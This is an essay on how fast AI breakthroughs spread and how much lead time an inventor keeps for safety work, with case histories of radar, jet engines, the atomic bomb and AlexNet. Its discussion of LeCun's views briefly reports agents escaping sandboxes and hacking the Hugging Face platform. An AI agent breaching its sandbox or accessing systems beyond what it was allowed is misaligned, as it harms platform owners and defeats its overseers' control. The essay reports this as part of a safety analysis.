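# How fast AI breakthroughs spread, and how much time that leaves for safety

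## What lead time means and why it matters for safety

In artificial intelligence (AI), lead time is the time between one developer getting a working capability and a rival getting an equivalent one. It matters for safety because while only one developer has a new and dangerous kind of system, that developer can study it, fix it or leave it switched off. Once a rival has it too, no single developer can make that choice for everyone. How soon that happens depends on how fast a technique or capability spreads from the first developer to others and into products.

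Some people think dangerous AI will need a kind of system nobody has invented yet, and they expect its inventors to make it safe before anyone else has it. Earlier breakthroughs offer evidence on whether the inventors would have enough time.

### Basic terms

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through layers of multiplication and addition. A picture or a sentence goes in as a list of numbers, and the list that comes out represents a label, a word or a move in a game. The output depends on the network's weights, or parameters, which are the adjustable numbers it multiplies by. A large system has billions of weights, set through training rather than by hand. In training, a computer repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the one its developers want, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.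 The trained network is called a model, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

A neural network's architecture is how its parts connect. A paradigm is the whole approach to building AI, including architecture, training method and data. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which come from a single paradigm. Developers take an architecture called the transformer, train it on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of good answers or on people's ratings of its answers. Replacing the transformer with another network that also predicts words would create a new architecture within the same paradigm.

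The frontier is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and sell access, or it can publish them as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Many recent systems also work as agents, which don't just answer but take actions, such as running programs or browsing the web, until they finish a task.

### The argument and its premises

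The case for expecting safety to arrive in time has four premises.

1. Today's methods will not produce dangerous general agents, however much computing power developers add.
2. A later paradigm might.
3. The inventors of that paradigm can design safety into it.
4. They will have time to do so before others deploy it.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has defended much of this for years, first as chief AI scientist at Meta and now as chairman of the start-up AMI Labs. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he called language models an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines, and in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) he is still waiting for "a few conceptual breakthroughs". He wants a system with a world model, a network that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that follows.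 The system would plan by searching for actions whose predicted results reach a goal, within guardrails that no plan may break. Lecture slides by LeCun (2024) describe such a system as safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that human-level AI is "not going to be an event" and that engineers will correct the guardrails step by step, much as they spent decades making turbojets reliable. He repeated the point in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, arguing that AI evolves gradually and in many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity.

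The claim about today's methods is already in dispute. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents are "totally preventable" and blamed leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test agents. He may be right about the break-in, but that doesn't settle how agents will behave as they grow more capable. If he is wrong about those agents, the dangerous paradigm has already been invented and several companies have it, so the only lead that matters is the current gap between those companies.

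LeCun has a fairly definite proposal for designing safety in. A world model predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. By applying the model repeatedly, the system can predict where a sequence of actions would lead. It then considers only the sequences whose predicted states satisfy every guardrail, and picks the one that ends nearest the goal. This is what LeCun meant when he told TIME that the system "by construction" cannot produce a forbidden output.

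The guarantee covers only the states the system predicts, so real outcomes can still be harmful. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works, warns that accurate prediction alone does not establish safety. Errors can also enter through the system's observations, its memory, its evaluation of plans or the way it carries them out, and they can persist when the system updates itself. Someone must also write the guardrails, which LeCun compares to drafting laws. He grants that developers will get some of them wrong and have to fix them after the system does something unexpected. Even by his account, then, safety by design requires repeated trial and repair on a working system.

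It also means that most of the work cannot start early. *yann lecun on agi and ai safety* quotes LeCun comparing worry about superhuman AI today to worry about turbojet safety in 1920, and LeCun told TIME that engineers "haven't even begun" on the problem because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system. If that is right, safety work begins at about the same time as the method starts to spread. The turbojet comparison is then less comforting than it sounds, because airliners took decades to become safe and, as TIME's editors noted, thousands of passengers died along the way.

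The argument also assumes that whoever makes the invention will care about safety. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, says it does. Its *Official launch* (2026) announced $1.03 billion in funding for systems that are "controllable and safe". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, is far more worried about AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to build an alternative to the leading companies' models. Neither AMI Labs nor LawZero is guaranteed to make the invention first.

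The remaining premise is about lead time. It holds only if the safety work can be finished before the method reaches someone who would deploy it without that work. LeCun's own expectations make this premise harder to defend, because LeCun does not expect the inventor to stay ahead for long. LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that any breakthrough is "going to be widely disseminated really quickly". Rivals invest in something once they know it is possible, and staff carry what they know from one company to the next. AMI Labs also promises "open publications and open source", which would shorten its own lead.

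LeCun relies on warning. If machines pass through the intelligence of a cat or a parrot on the way to ours, everyone will see them coming and can work on guardrails. But gradual progress that everyone can see gives no one a lead. LeCun accepts this, and expects some developers to build controllable systems and use them against any that go rogue. That plan also has a timing problem. The controllable systems must be about as capable as the rogue ones and arrive about as early, despite the safety tax, which is the extra time, money or lost performance involved in making a system safe.

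People disagree about how much warning to expect. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who also expects a new paradigm, thinks there will be very little. One participant in the discussion of *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, a post on the forum LessWrong about LeCun's views, said this disagreement was probably more important for technical experts to debate than whether people would stop building a system they knew to be unsafe.

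### Four clocks

An AI breakthrough spreads through a series of events, so the time it takes depends on which event we count as the end. We can measure four periods, which all start when a method first works in its inventor's laboratory and end at different points.

Time to first copy ends when another developer has a working system that uses the same method, even if it is weaker. After that, the inventor can no longer keep the method out of use by staying silent or holding back a product, and has to persuade others not to use it.

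Lead time in the strict sense is time to parity, which ends when a rival's system performs as well as the original did. The inventor may have built a better system by then, so a rival can reach parity and still trail the frontier. This fixed standard is the useful one for safety because a system that was dangerous when first run does not become harmless just because a better one exists.

Time to open weights ends when anyone can download a model that uses the method. This step differs from the others because the developer loses control of the model, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explained to a US Senate committee in July 2023. A company that runs its own model can watch how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but it can do none of this after an uncontrolled release. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) recounts the testimony because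 LeCun reposted a video of it on 22 November 2026 and accused Amodei of exaggerating the danger since GPT-2. OpenAI at first released only a reduced version of that language model, in 2019, because it feared mass-produced fake news. Researchers at Cornell then tested how credible its texts were, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for a version half its size. LeCun has a point about GPT-2, but the scores do not bear on Amodei's argument, which concerns what a developer can still do if a released model turns out to be dangerous.

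Time to a mass product ends when large numbers of the general public use a product built on the method, no matter who sells it. A flaw then reaches millions of people at once, and companies would lose revenue by withdrawing the system.

These events don't have to happen in that order. An inventor can sell a mass-market product before any rival has a copy, and a company can publish the weights of a mediocre copy long before anyone matches the original.

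Claims about how fast AI breakthroughs spread often mix up different measures of lead time. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers on deep learning for speech recognition, practically every mobile speech system used a neural network. This is the time from publication to a mass product. LeCun also told the Lex Fridman Podcast that others reproduced AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, "within three months". He did not say who did it or how well the copy played. If the copy was as strong as AlphaGo, DeepMind had almost no lead, but a weak imitation within three months would be unremarkable.

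### Hidden lead and usable time

Rivals can't start copying a capability until they know it exists. The hidden lead is the part of the lead time before outsiders find out. It can come from deliberate secrecy or from the months ordinarily spent checking a result, writing a paper or building a product. An announcement ends the hidden lead even if it contains no technical detail, because, as LeCun says, just knowing that something is possible helps a competitor a good deal.

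Lead times counted from papers and product launches, the easiest dates to find, are usually too short because they leave out the time the inventor had the breakthrough before making it public. Copying can also look faster than it was, since a rival that matches a new system three months after its launch may have been working on the same idea for two years.

A hidden lead gives the inventor time without direct competition, but it is hard to plan around because nobody in the laboratory knows when a leak will end it or whether a rival already has the same method working.

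Nor can the inventor use the whole lead for safety. A rough formula is

usable time = *T* − *r* − *h*

where *T* is the time from the method first working to the event that makes it dangerous in other hands. The letter *r* stands for recognition, the time the inventor takes to be sure of what it has. Early versions of a new method can be weak and erratic, and careful researchers repeat a result before they believe it. The letter *h* stands for handover, the time other developers need to obtain a safety technique, fit it to their own systems and test it. An inventor that cares only about its own system can ignore *h*, but the rivals' copies are then as dangerous as they would have been anyway. Even the remainder is an upper limit, because the same researchers and the same computers are also in demand for the next product.

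An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Laboratory A gets a new method working in month 0, confirms the result in month 3 and announces it in month 7. Its rival B has a weaker copy in month 10 and builds it into a phone assistant with a hundred million users in month 14. In month 18, a third company publishes the weights of a mid-level model that uses the same method. B's system matches A's original in month 27. Other developers would need six months to adopt a safety technique from A, so confirming the result and sharing the technique would take nine months in total.

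| Event | Months since the method first worked | Months since the announcement | Usable time for A, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Mass product | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Open weights | 18 | 11 | 9 |
| Parity | 27 | 20 | 18 |

A historian could correctly report a lead of three months or 27 months for the same breakthrough, depending on whether they counted from the announcement to the first copy or from the first working version to parity. Which row matters for safety depends on how strong a system has to be before it can do serious harm. If a system has to match A's original to be dangerous, A has a year and a half to find a safety technique, but if B's weaker copy is already dangerous, A has a month.

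Suppose that A believes in open publication, as AMI Labs does, and announces the method in month 3, as soon as it is sure. If its rivals then take as long as before, they do everything four months earlier. B has its copy in month 6, and even a safety technique that A had ready on the day of the announcement would not be in place elsewhere until month 9. In return, outsiders can join the safety work four months sooner. LeCun would accept that trade. He says in the conversation with Manyika that "the more secretive you become, the more you slow yourself down," and that a problem this hard needs the whole scientific community. Early publication helps safety only if the outsiders shorten the safety work by more than the four months that rivals gain.

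## 1940–1964: Radar, jet engines and the atomic bomb

Microwave radar, the jet engine and the atomic bomb all began largely in secret, but historians have since studied the archives. So we can date their spread from the first working device instead of from an announcement, and see how much of each lead stayed hidden and what ended it.

### Radar

Radar finds a ship or an aircraft by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. Shorter waves give a sharper picture and need a smaller aerial, which can fit inside an aeroplane, but at the start of the war nobody in Britain could generate them with enough power. On 21 February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at Birmingham University, switched on their cavity magnetron, which could. It was a copper block with six hollows. Electrons circling in a magnetic field made the hollows resonate, much as blowing across the neck of a bottle makes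 a note. The magnetron gave bursts of 400 watts at a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres, about ten times the power of the klystron tubes then available, according to *The development of E1189 magnetron*.

This magnetron was still a laboratory instrument with a large electromagnet. Engineers at the General Electric Company's laboratories in Wembley heard about it in April, and by 29 June they were testing a sealed version with a permanent magnet, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. That autumn a mission under Sir Henry Tizard took a magnetron to the United States. The British had hesitated to reveal it, Brittain writes in *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age*, but the Americans received it as a gift within about eight months of its first working.

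Germany got the magnetron from a British Stirling bomber that crashed near Rotterdam in early February 1943. The plane carried H2S, a magnetron radar that showed bomber crews the ground below, and Britain had allowed its use over continental Europe since July 1942. Within two weeks of the crash, the Germans set up a committee with sweeping powers, Bauer (2009) reports in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*. By May, Telefunken had delivered at least four copies of the magnetron. Complete radar sets were harder to make because Germany lacked cobalt for the magnets. Radiomuseum's *German Multi-Cavity Magnetrons* describes engineers finishing the few they built with magnets from other crashed or captured planes.

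Britain therefore had the magnetron about 39 months before Germany made its first copy. The device stayed secret for 36 of those months, and German engineers needed only three to copy it once they had a sample. Britain could have kept the secret longer by not flying the magnetron over enemy territory, but its bombers would have had to do without it. A company faces a similar choice when it decides whether to release a product.

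Engineers in France, Russia and Japan had invented cavity magnetrons before Randall and Boot did in Britain, but had not pursued them, as IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2019) points out. This contradicts what Diprose, in *The Cavity Magnetron*, calls the conventional story, that Randall and Boot invented the device almost out of nowhere. Britain was ahead because it saw what the device was for and put an industrial laboratory to work on it within weeks.

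### Jet engines

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, patented a jet engine in 1930. Hans von Ohain independently began work on one in Germany a few years later, and by the end of 1937 both men had run engines on the ground. Von Ohain's engine flew first, in a Heinkel aircraft on 27 August 1939, and Whittle's flew on 15 May 1941. Germany's lead was almost 21 months measured by first flights, but close to nothing measured by first ground tests. Secrecy could not have made Germany's lead longer, since neither side was copying the other.

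The Soviet Union saved time by starting from a British design. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviets the Nene, one of the best jet engines of the day. Soviet engineers copied the engine and designed the MiG-15 fighter around it. The plane first flew in December 1947 and was fighting American jets over Korea by November 1950.

Copying a leading engine has since become much harder. Only a handful of countries can make military jet engines, and China has spent billions of dollars trying to join them, according to *Powering Proliferation* (Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues). In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) attribute the difficulty to complexity and argue that imitation no longer saves time or money. They point out that Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought* before the First World War, whereas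 China still struggles to match American fighters. Gilli and Gilli also note, in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

This argument is about matching a mature technology. The Soviet Union could copy the Nene, which dated from the first decade of jet engines, because the technology had not yet been refined much. The inventor of a new AI paradigm would be closer to Rolls-Royce's position in 1946 than to an American engine maker's today, so it could not count on complexity to slow its rivals.

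### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to Britain, saw how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a neutron struck a nucleus and knocked out two more neutrons, those could strike further nuclei, and the reaction would grow explosively. He patented this chain reaction and had the British government keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters, cables and interviews to trace what followed. Leading British physicists thought that the reaction would not work and that secrecy was alien to science.

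In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. If this process, called fission, released enough neutrons, it could sustain Szilard's chain reaction. By then Szilard was in New York, where he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep quiet about the possibility. Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team he rightly believed to be working on fission, and warned him that a cable asking for secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission work but not secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

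The Columbia group had found the same thing and was holding its papers back. Szilard and his friends then cabled Paris with a full plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them, and the results would circulate privately among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The plan came close to working. Two prominent British physicists promised support, the editor of the main American journal was involved, and even Niels Bohr, who doubted that secrecy was possible, went along. But Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now".

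Joliot's team had several reasons to publish. Joliot believed in open science. If the team stayed silent and others did not, it would lose the credit and perhaps the money for developing nuclear power. As far as the French knew, only two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group were behind the pact, and an inaccurate American news release made them think the secret was already out. They also expected an atomic bomb to be many years away, if one ever came. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The figure was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and the government held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the authorities.

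Szilard had more success keeping results secret in 1940, once the war had begun. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that graphite, which is nearly pure carbon, would work. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the number, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, took Szilard's side and Fermi complied. Later that year German scientists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and gave up on graphite. They turned instead to heavy water, a rare form of water that they had to get from a plant in Norway. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the plant, and Germany never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

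Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The philosopher Toby Ord is less sure. He notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Soviet physicists published an accurate account of graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently never noticed. A paper with Fermi's name on it would have been harder to miss, so withholding it may have kept Germany from its best route to a reactor, though nobody can show that it did.

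Szilard's other success that spring probably mattered less. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new element, plutonium, that could power a bomb. Plutonium is far easier to separate from uranium than uranium's own rare explosive form is. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay his paper. According to Ord, German physicists had the same idea by July, so the delay kept it from them for about two months.

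By the summer of 1940, a committee of physicists was screening American fission papers and withholding the sensitive ones. It had taken almost a year and a half, and the fall of France, to establish this system. But Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent American physicists were vanishing from the journals, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

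The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, over 49 months later. The public learned of the bomb three weeks after the American test, when one destroyed Hiroshima, but Soviet leaders already knew about it. A British official had given them a summary of Britain's research in September 1941, and in March 1943 they learned from spies that reactors could make plutonium. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, sent them a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

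Spying is usually estimated to have saved the Soviets one to two years, according to Ord. The historian Richard Rhodes favours two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in 1943 instead of from an official American report in August 1945. The historian David Holloway speaks of "months or even years", according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). On these figures, America's lead would have been five or six years at most without the spies. Raw material may have mattered as much as stolen plans, since Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, estimated that uranium seized in Germany brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year.

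The American budget helps explain why even detailed plans left years of work. About 80 per cent of it went to the two huge sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and only 4 per cent to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. The Soviet Union had to build its own industry to produce these materials.

It also lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing a job and cannot fully write down. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* argues that Soviet engineers had to reinvent American practices even though they had the plans. The British had to do the same after losing American help in 1946, despite having sent scientists to Los Alamos. The best evidence comes from the United States, which opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952. Livermore had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests failed, and one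 left the test tower standing.

Livermore's designers were trying out new materials and methods, and the Soviet programme was held back by a lack of factories as well as a lack of skill, so neither case isolates the effect of missing skill. A lack of design knowledge alone seems to have been a fairly weak barrier. In the American government's Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, three young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible design from public information. Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but will probably not stop it.

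Ord's dates for the first five nuclear powers show how uneven the spread was.

| Country | First fission bomb | Years after the US | First hydrogen bomb | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 or 1955 | 1 or 3 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion, which can release far more energy. The Soviet test of August 1953 came "a scant nine months" after the first American one, according to CIA historians quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. But that bomb was weaker and got most of its power from fission. The Soviet Union tested a true hydrogen bomb only in November 1955, three years after the first American test. Both gaps are shorter than the four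 years for the fission bomb, probably because the Soviet Union now had the reactors, the uranium and an experienced team.

American officials' early estimate of how long their atomic lead would last was better than later intelligence forecasts. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime science, warned the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years. The 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 date three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb and three days before President Truman announced the test.

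### Four years alone

The United States was slow to build an arsenal. In January 1946 military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs when they had around seven, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Secrecy was so tight that Truman did not learn how few bombs there were until 1947, and he was visibly shocked. The arsenal passed 100 bombs in 1949. The West also did not use its monopoly to launch a preventive war, as the Federation of American Scientists points out.

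The United States did try to put the bomb under international control. In 1944, Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating before an arms race began, but Churchill refused. Few other officials knew about the project, so serious planning began only after Hiroshima. Secrecy had kept the technology from some rivals, but it had also left governments less time to prepare.

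In March 1946, experts including Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos, completed a detailed plan for a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no nation would be helpless if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages. Part of the plan relied on "denaturing", or adding something to nuclear fuel so that it could still run a power station but could not readily be used in a bomb. Other scientists objected at once, and denaturing never proved workable.

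Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, made its terms stricter. No country could veto punishment for a violation, and the Soviet Union would have to open its uranium resources to a survey before the United States gave up anything important. The Soviet counterproposal kept the veto and required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended its chances.

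Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to defeat the Baruch Plan, including mistrust and conflicting global interests. They write that by the middle of 1946 the United States had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, and that the Soviet Union had similar motives. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, negotiations continued until the Soviet test of 1949 ended the chance of a deal. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, that chance ended much sooner. The United States was the only country with the bomb for 49 months. It had a detailed plan on offer for about nine of them, and believed in it for only part of that time. Stalin had ordered a crash programme as soon as he heard about Hiroshima, and told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he needed, according to The New York Review of Books.

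### What carries over to software

LeCun says of AI that rivals invest in something once they know it is possible, and this was already true of the atomic bomb. After Hiroshima, governments knew that a bomb could be built, so funding a programme no longer meant risking a fortune on something that might be impossible.

The bomb's dependence on materials and factories mostly does not carry over to AI. A country with a perfect blueprint for a bomb still had to find uranium, purify it and build a plant, and it needed more material for each additional bomb. A trained AI model is a computer file, so anyone who obtains it has the finished system rather than the plans, and can copy it for almost nothing. A rival that knows only the method must train its own model, which takes a great many computer chips, though these are easier to buy than plutonium.

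The lesson about skill partly carries over to AI. Dennis tells how biologists once needed a technician with "golden hands" to make PCR, a method of copying DNA, work at all, but could later buy a machine. Know-how about training AI models can likewise be built into published software, or it can spread when an engineer changes jobs. Finished software may still be hard to match. In War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, the Gillis point out that a fighter's software runs to millions of lines, so even 5.9 errors per thousand lines leave thousands of faults to find. Finding them would slow a rival trying to match a mature product more than one trying to get a first copy working.

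Ord judges that even an AI laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas within two months to two years, leaving its rivals "only just behind". He therefore argues that safety research should proceed alongside the main work instead of waiting until the system is almost ready. The history of the bomb supports only part of this argument. The Soviet Union learned about the plutonium route in March 1943 but needed more than six years to explode a plutonium bomb, so the leaked idea did not put it just behind. War, a shortage of uranium and a lack of factories caused most of the delay. An AI rival that already had the chips and the engineers would have much less to build.

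Outsiders would also find it harder to tell how close that rival was. Zaidi and Dafoe note that other countries can detect nuclear tests, and that governments can control the supply of nuclear materials with fairly little disruption to industry. AI is spread across many private companies and has far more civilian uses, so inspectors would have more to check and would be less sure of their findings.

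## 2012–2015: Convolutional networks after AlexNet

In October 2012, AlexNet, a convolutional network (a kind of neural network suited to images), won a contest for recognising objects in photographs. Rivals had to build almost nothing before they could copy it, because they could buy the hardware in a shop and download the training pictures. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton.

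### How AlexNet worked

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers that give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. A convolutional network slides small patches of weights, called filters, across this grid. At every position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the results. The sum is large where the picture matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a particular angle, so each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps to pick out combinations of patterns, and after several layers the network responds to whole shapes. The last layers turn those responses into a probability for each category of object.

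Using the same filter across the whole picture greatly reduces the number of weights a layer needs. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which makes about 35,000 weights. The layer outputs 290,400 numbers. If each output had its own weight for every number in the picture, the layer would need about 44 billion weights.

Nobody draws the filters by hand. The network learns them by gradient descent, starting from random weights. After each small batch of pictures, the computer works out how much the error *E* would change if each weight *w* rose slightly, and adjusts every weight by the same rule:

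new *w* = *w* − *ε* × (slope of *E* with respect to *w*)

where *ε* is a small step size. AlexNet went through its 1.2 million training pictures about 90 times, in batches of 128.

Convolutional networks already existed, and *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes what made one work on ordinary photographs. The network used rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The usual alternative, a function called tanh, has a slope close to zero for large inputs, so the weights barely change during training. In a small trial, a network with ReLUs learned six times faster than one with tanh. A network with 60 million weights can also memorise its training pictures. To prevent this, the team used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some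 layers at each training step, so that no neuron can rely on any other.

The pictures came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and her students completed in 2009 by paying people online to label photographs. Training ran on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for video games and can do many multiplications at once. It took five to six days on a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). The cards cost $500 each at launch, according to Kris Yotam's wiki.

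In the ImageNet contest, a program names five categories for each picture, and its answer counts as an error if the right category is not among them. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 per cent, or 16.4 per cent without extra training pictures. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, used hand-designed features and had an error rate of 26.2 per cent.

### Copies, products and a sale

ImageNet's organisers released the full results on 13 October 2012. AlexNet's inventors published their fast code for training on graphics cards. Rivals managed without the complete source code, which came out only in March 2025, after Hsu's museum had spent five years negotiating with Google.

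Google was among the first to copy AlexNet. Rosenberg (2013), in *Improving Photo Search*, recalls that Google engineers trained similar models on the company's own software and found that they doubled the average precision of the other approaches Google had tried. Google bought the rights only after that, so a rival had a first copy before it had any help from the inventors.

According to Metz's book on the period, the Chinese search company Baidu had offered Hinton $12 million, but he formed a three-person company called DNNresearch and invited other bids, which came from Google, Microsoft and a young London start-up called DeepMind. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) places the auction in a hotel room at Lake Tahoe in December 2012. Google won, paying $44 million according to BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*. The University of Toronto announced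 the deal on 12 March 2013 in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google*.

Google hired AlexNet's inventors but did not gain a monopoly on deep networks. It had told Hinton that he could run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's, according to MIT Technology Review, but his paper was public. Baidu and Microsoft lost the auction but still deployed deep networks widely. Facebook hired Yann LeCun to build its AI laboratory, according to Tag1's *what the ai insiders knew*, and in 2014 its researchers described DeepFace, a neural network for matching faces.

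On 23 May 2013, Google (2013) announced the first mass product, which let people search their own photographs for things they had never labelled. Rosenberg counts "just a little over six months" from academic laboratory to launch. At launch, researchers had not yet described adversarial examples, pictures altered almost invisibly so that a network like Google's mislabels them.

ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists eighteen teams in the classification event of the next contest, which closed on 22 November 2013. Sixteen of them used convolutional networks, up from one team in six a year earlier. Nine of the eighteen beat AlexNet's 16.4 per cent error rate, and the winner, a start-up called Clarifai, reached 11.7 per cent on the same training data. The University of Amsterdam had a convolutional network running on an iPhone 5s at two pictures a second. Its error rate was 16.6 per cent, close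 to what AlexNet had achieved on a computer in a bedroom about fourteen months earlier.

Trained weights were public by then too. One 2013 entry, from NEC and the University of Missouri, relied on an image-recognition model that anyone could download. A group at Berkeley had published code that reproduced AlexNet and promised the matching weights. The code's successor, Caffe, was a free software package that came with trained reference models and could process over 40 million images a day on a single graphics card, according to Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014), in *Caffe*. The AlexNet weights carried a non-commercial licence, according to *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Software Frameworks* (2015), so companies could study them but had to train their own for products, which was not very difficult with Caffe. The Oxford team that came second in classification in 2014 also built on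 Caffe.

| Event | Date, at the latest | Months after the 2012 results |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | March 2013 | 5 |
| Mass product | May 2013 | 7 |
| Open weights | November 2013 | 13 |
| Parity | November 2013 | 13 |

Parity probably came sooner than the table shows, since the contest measured it only once a year and Google's private models may have been as good by the spring. However, the count leaves out the time Krizhevsky's network was ahead before the contest. Hsu writes that Krizhevsky started in 2011 and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network before it beat its competitors, so that time can't have been long, perhaps a few months.

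A different system took the lead every year for three years. Google won in 2014 with an error rate of 6.7 per cent. Microsoft's ResNet, whose extra connections let signals skip layers, won in 2015. Its error rate was 3.57 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a trained person, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). ResNet's error rate was less than a quarter of AlexNet's.

### Slow recognition, fast copying

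LeCun began training convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, and banks later used them to read cheques. The networks took until 2012, 23 years after that first work, to become the leading method in computer vision, and nearly everyone in the field adopted them within another year.

Much of that wait was due to a lack of data and computing power, not prejudice. In a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and his colleagues write that deep networks had needed far more labelled pictures and vastly more computation than anyone had in the 1980s. Nvidia released the software that opened its graphics cards to general computing in 2007, and ImageNet followed in 2009. So for about three years, any competent group could have tried what the Toronto students tried.

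Those three years are harder to excuse. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland trained a convolutional network on graphics cards and won four image-recognition contests with it. Hsu says these results, which were on smaller collections of pictures, did not change the field. Around the time of AlexNet, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and others on the grounds that a neural network offered no insight into how to design a vision system. When Krizhevsky presented the winning network in Florence, experienced researchers were still not convinced, although LeCun, who was in the audience, called it a turning point.

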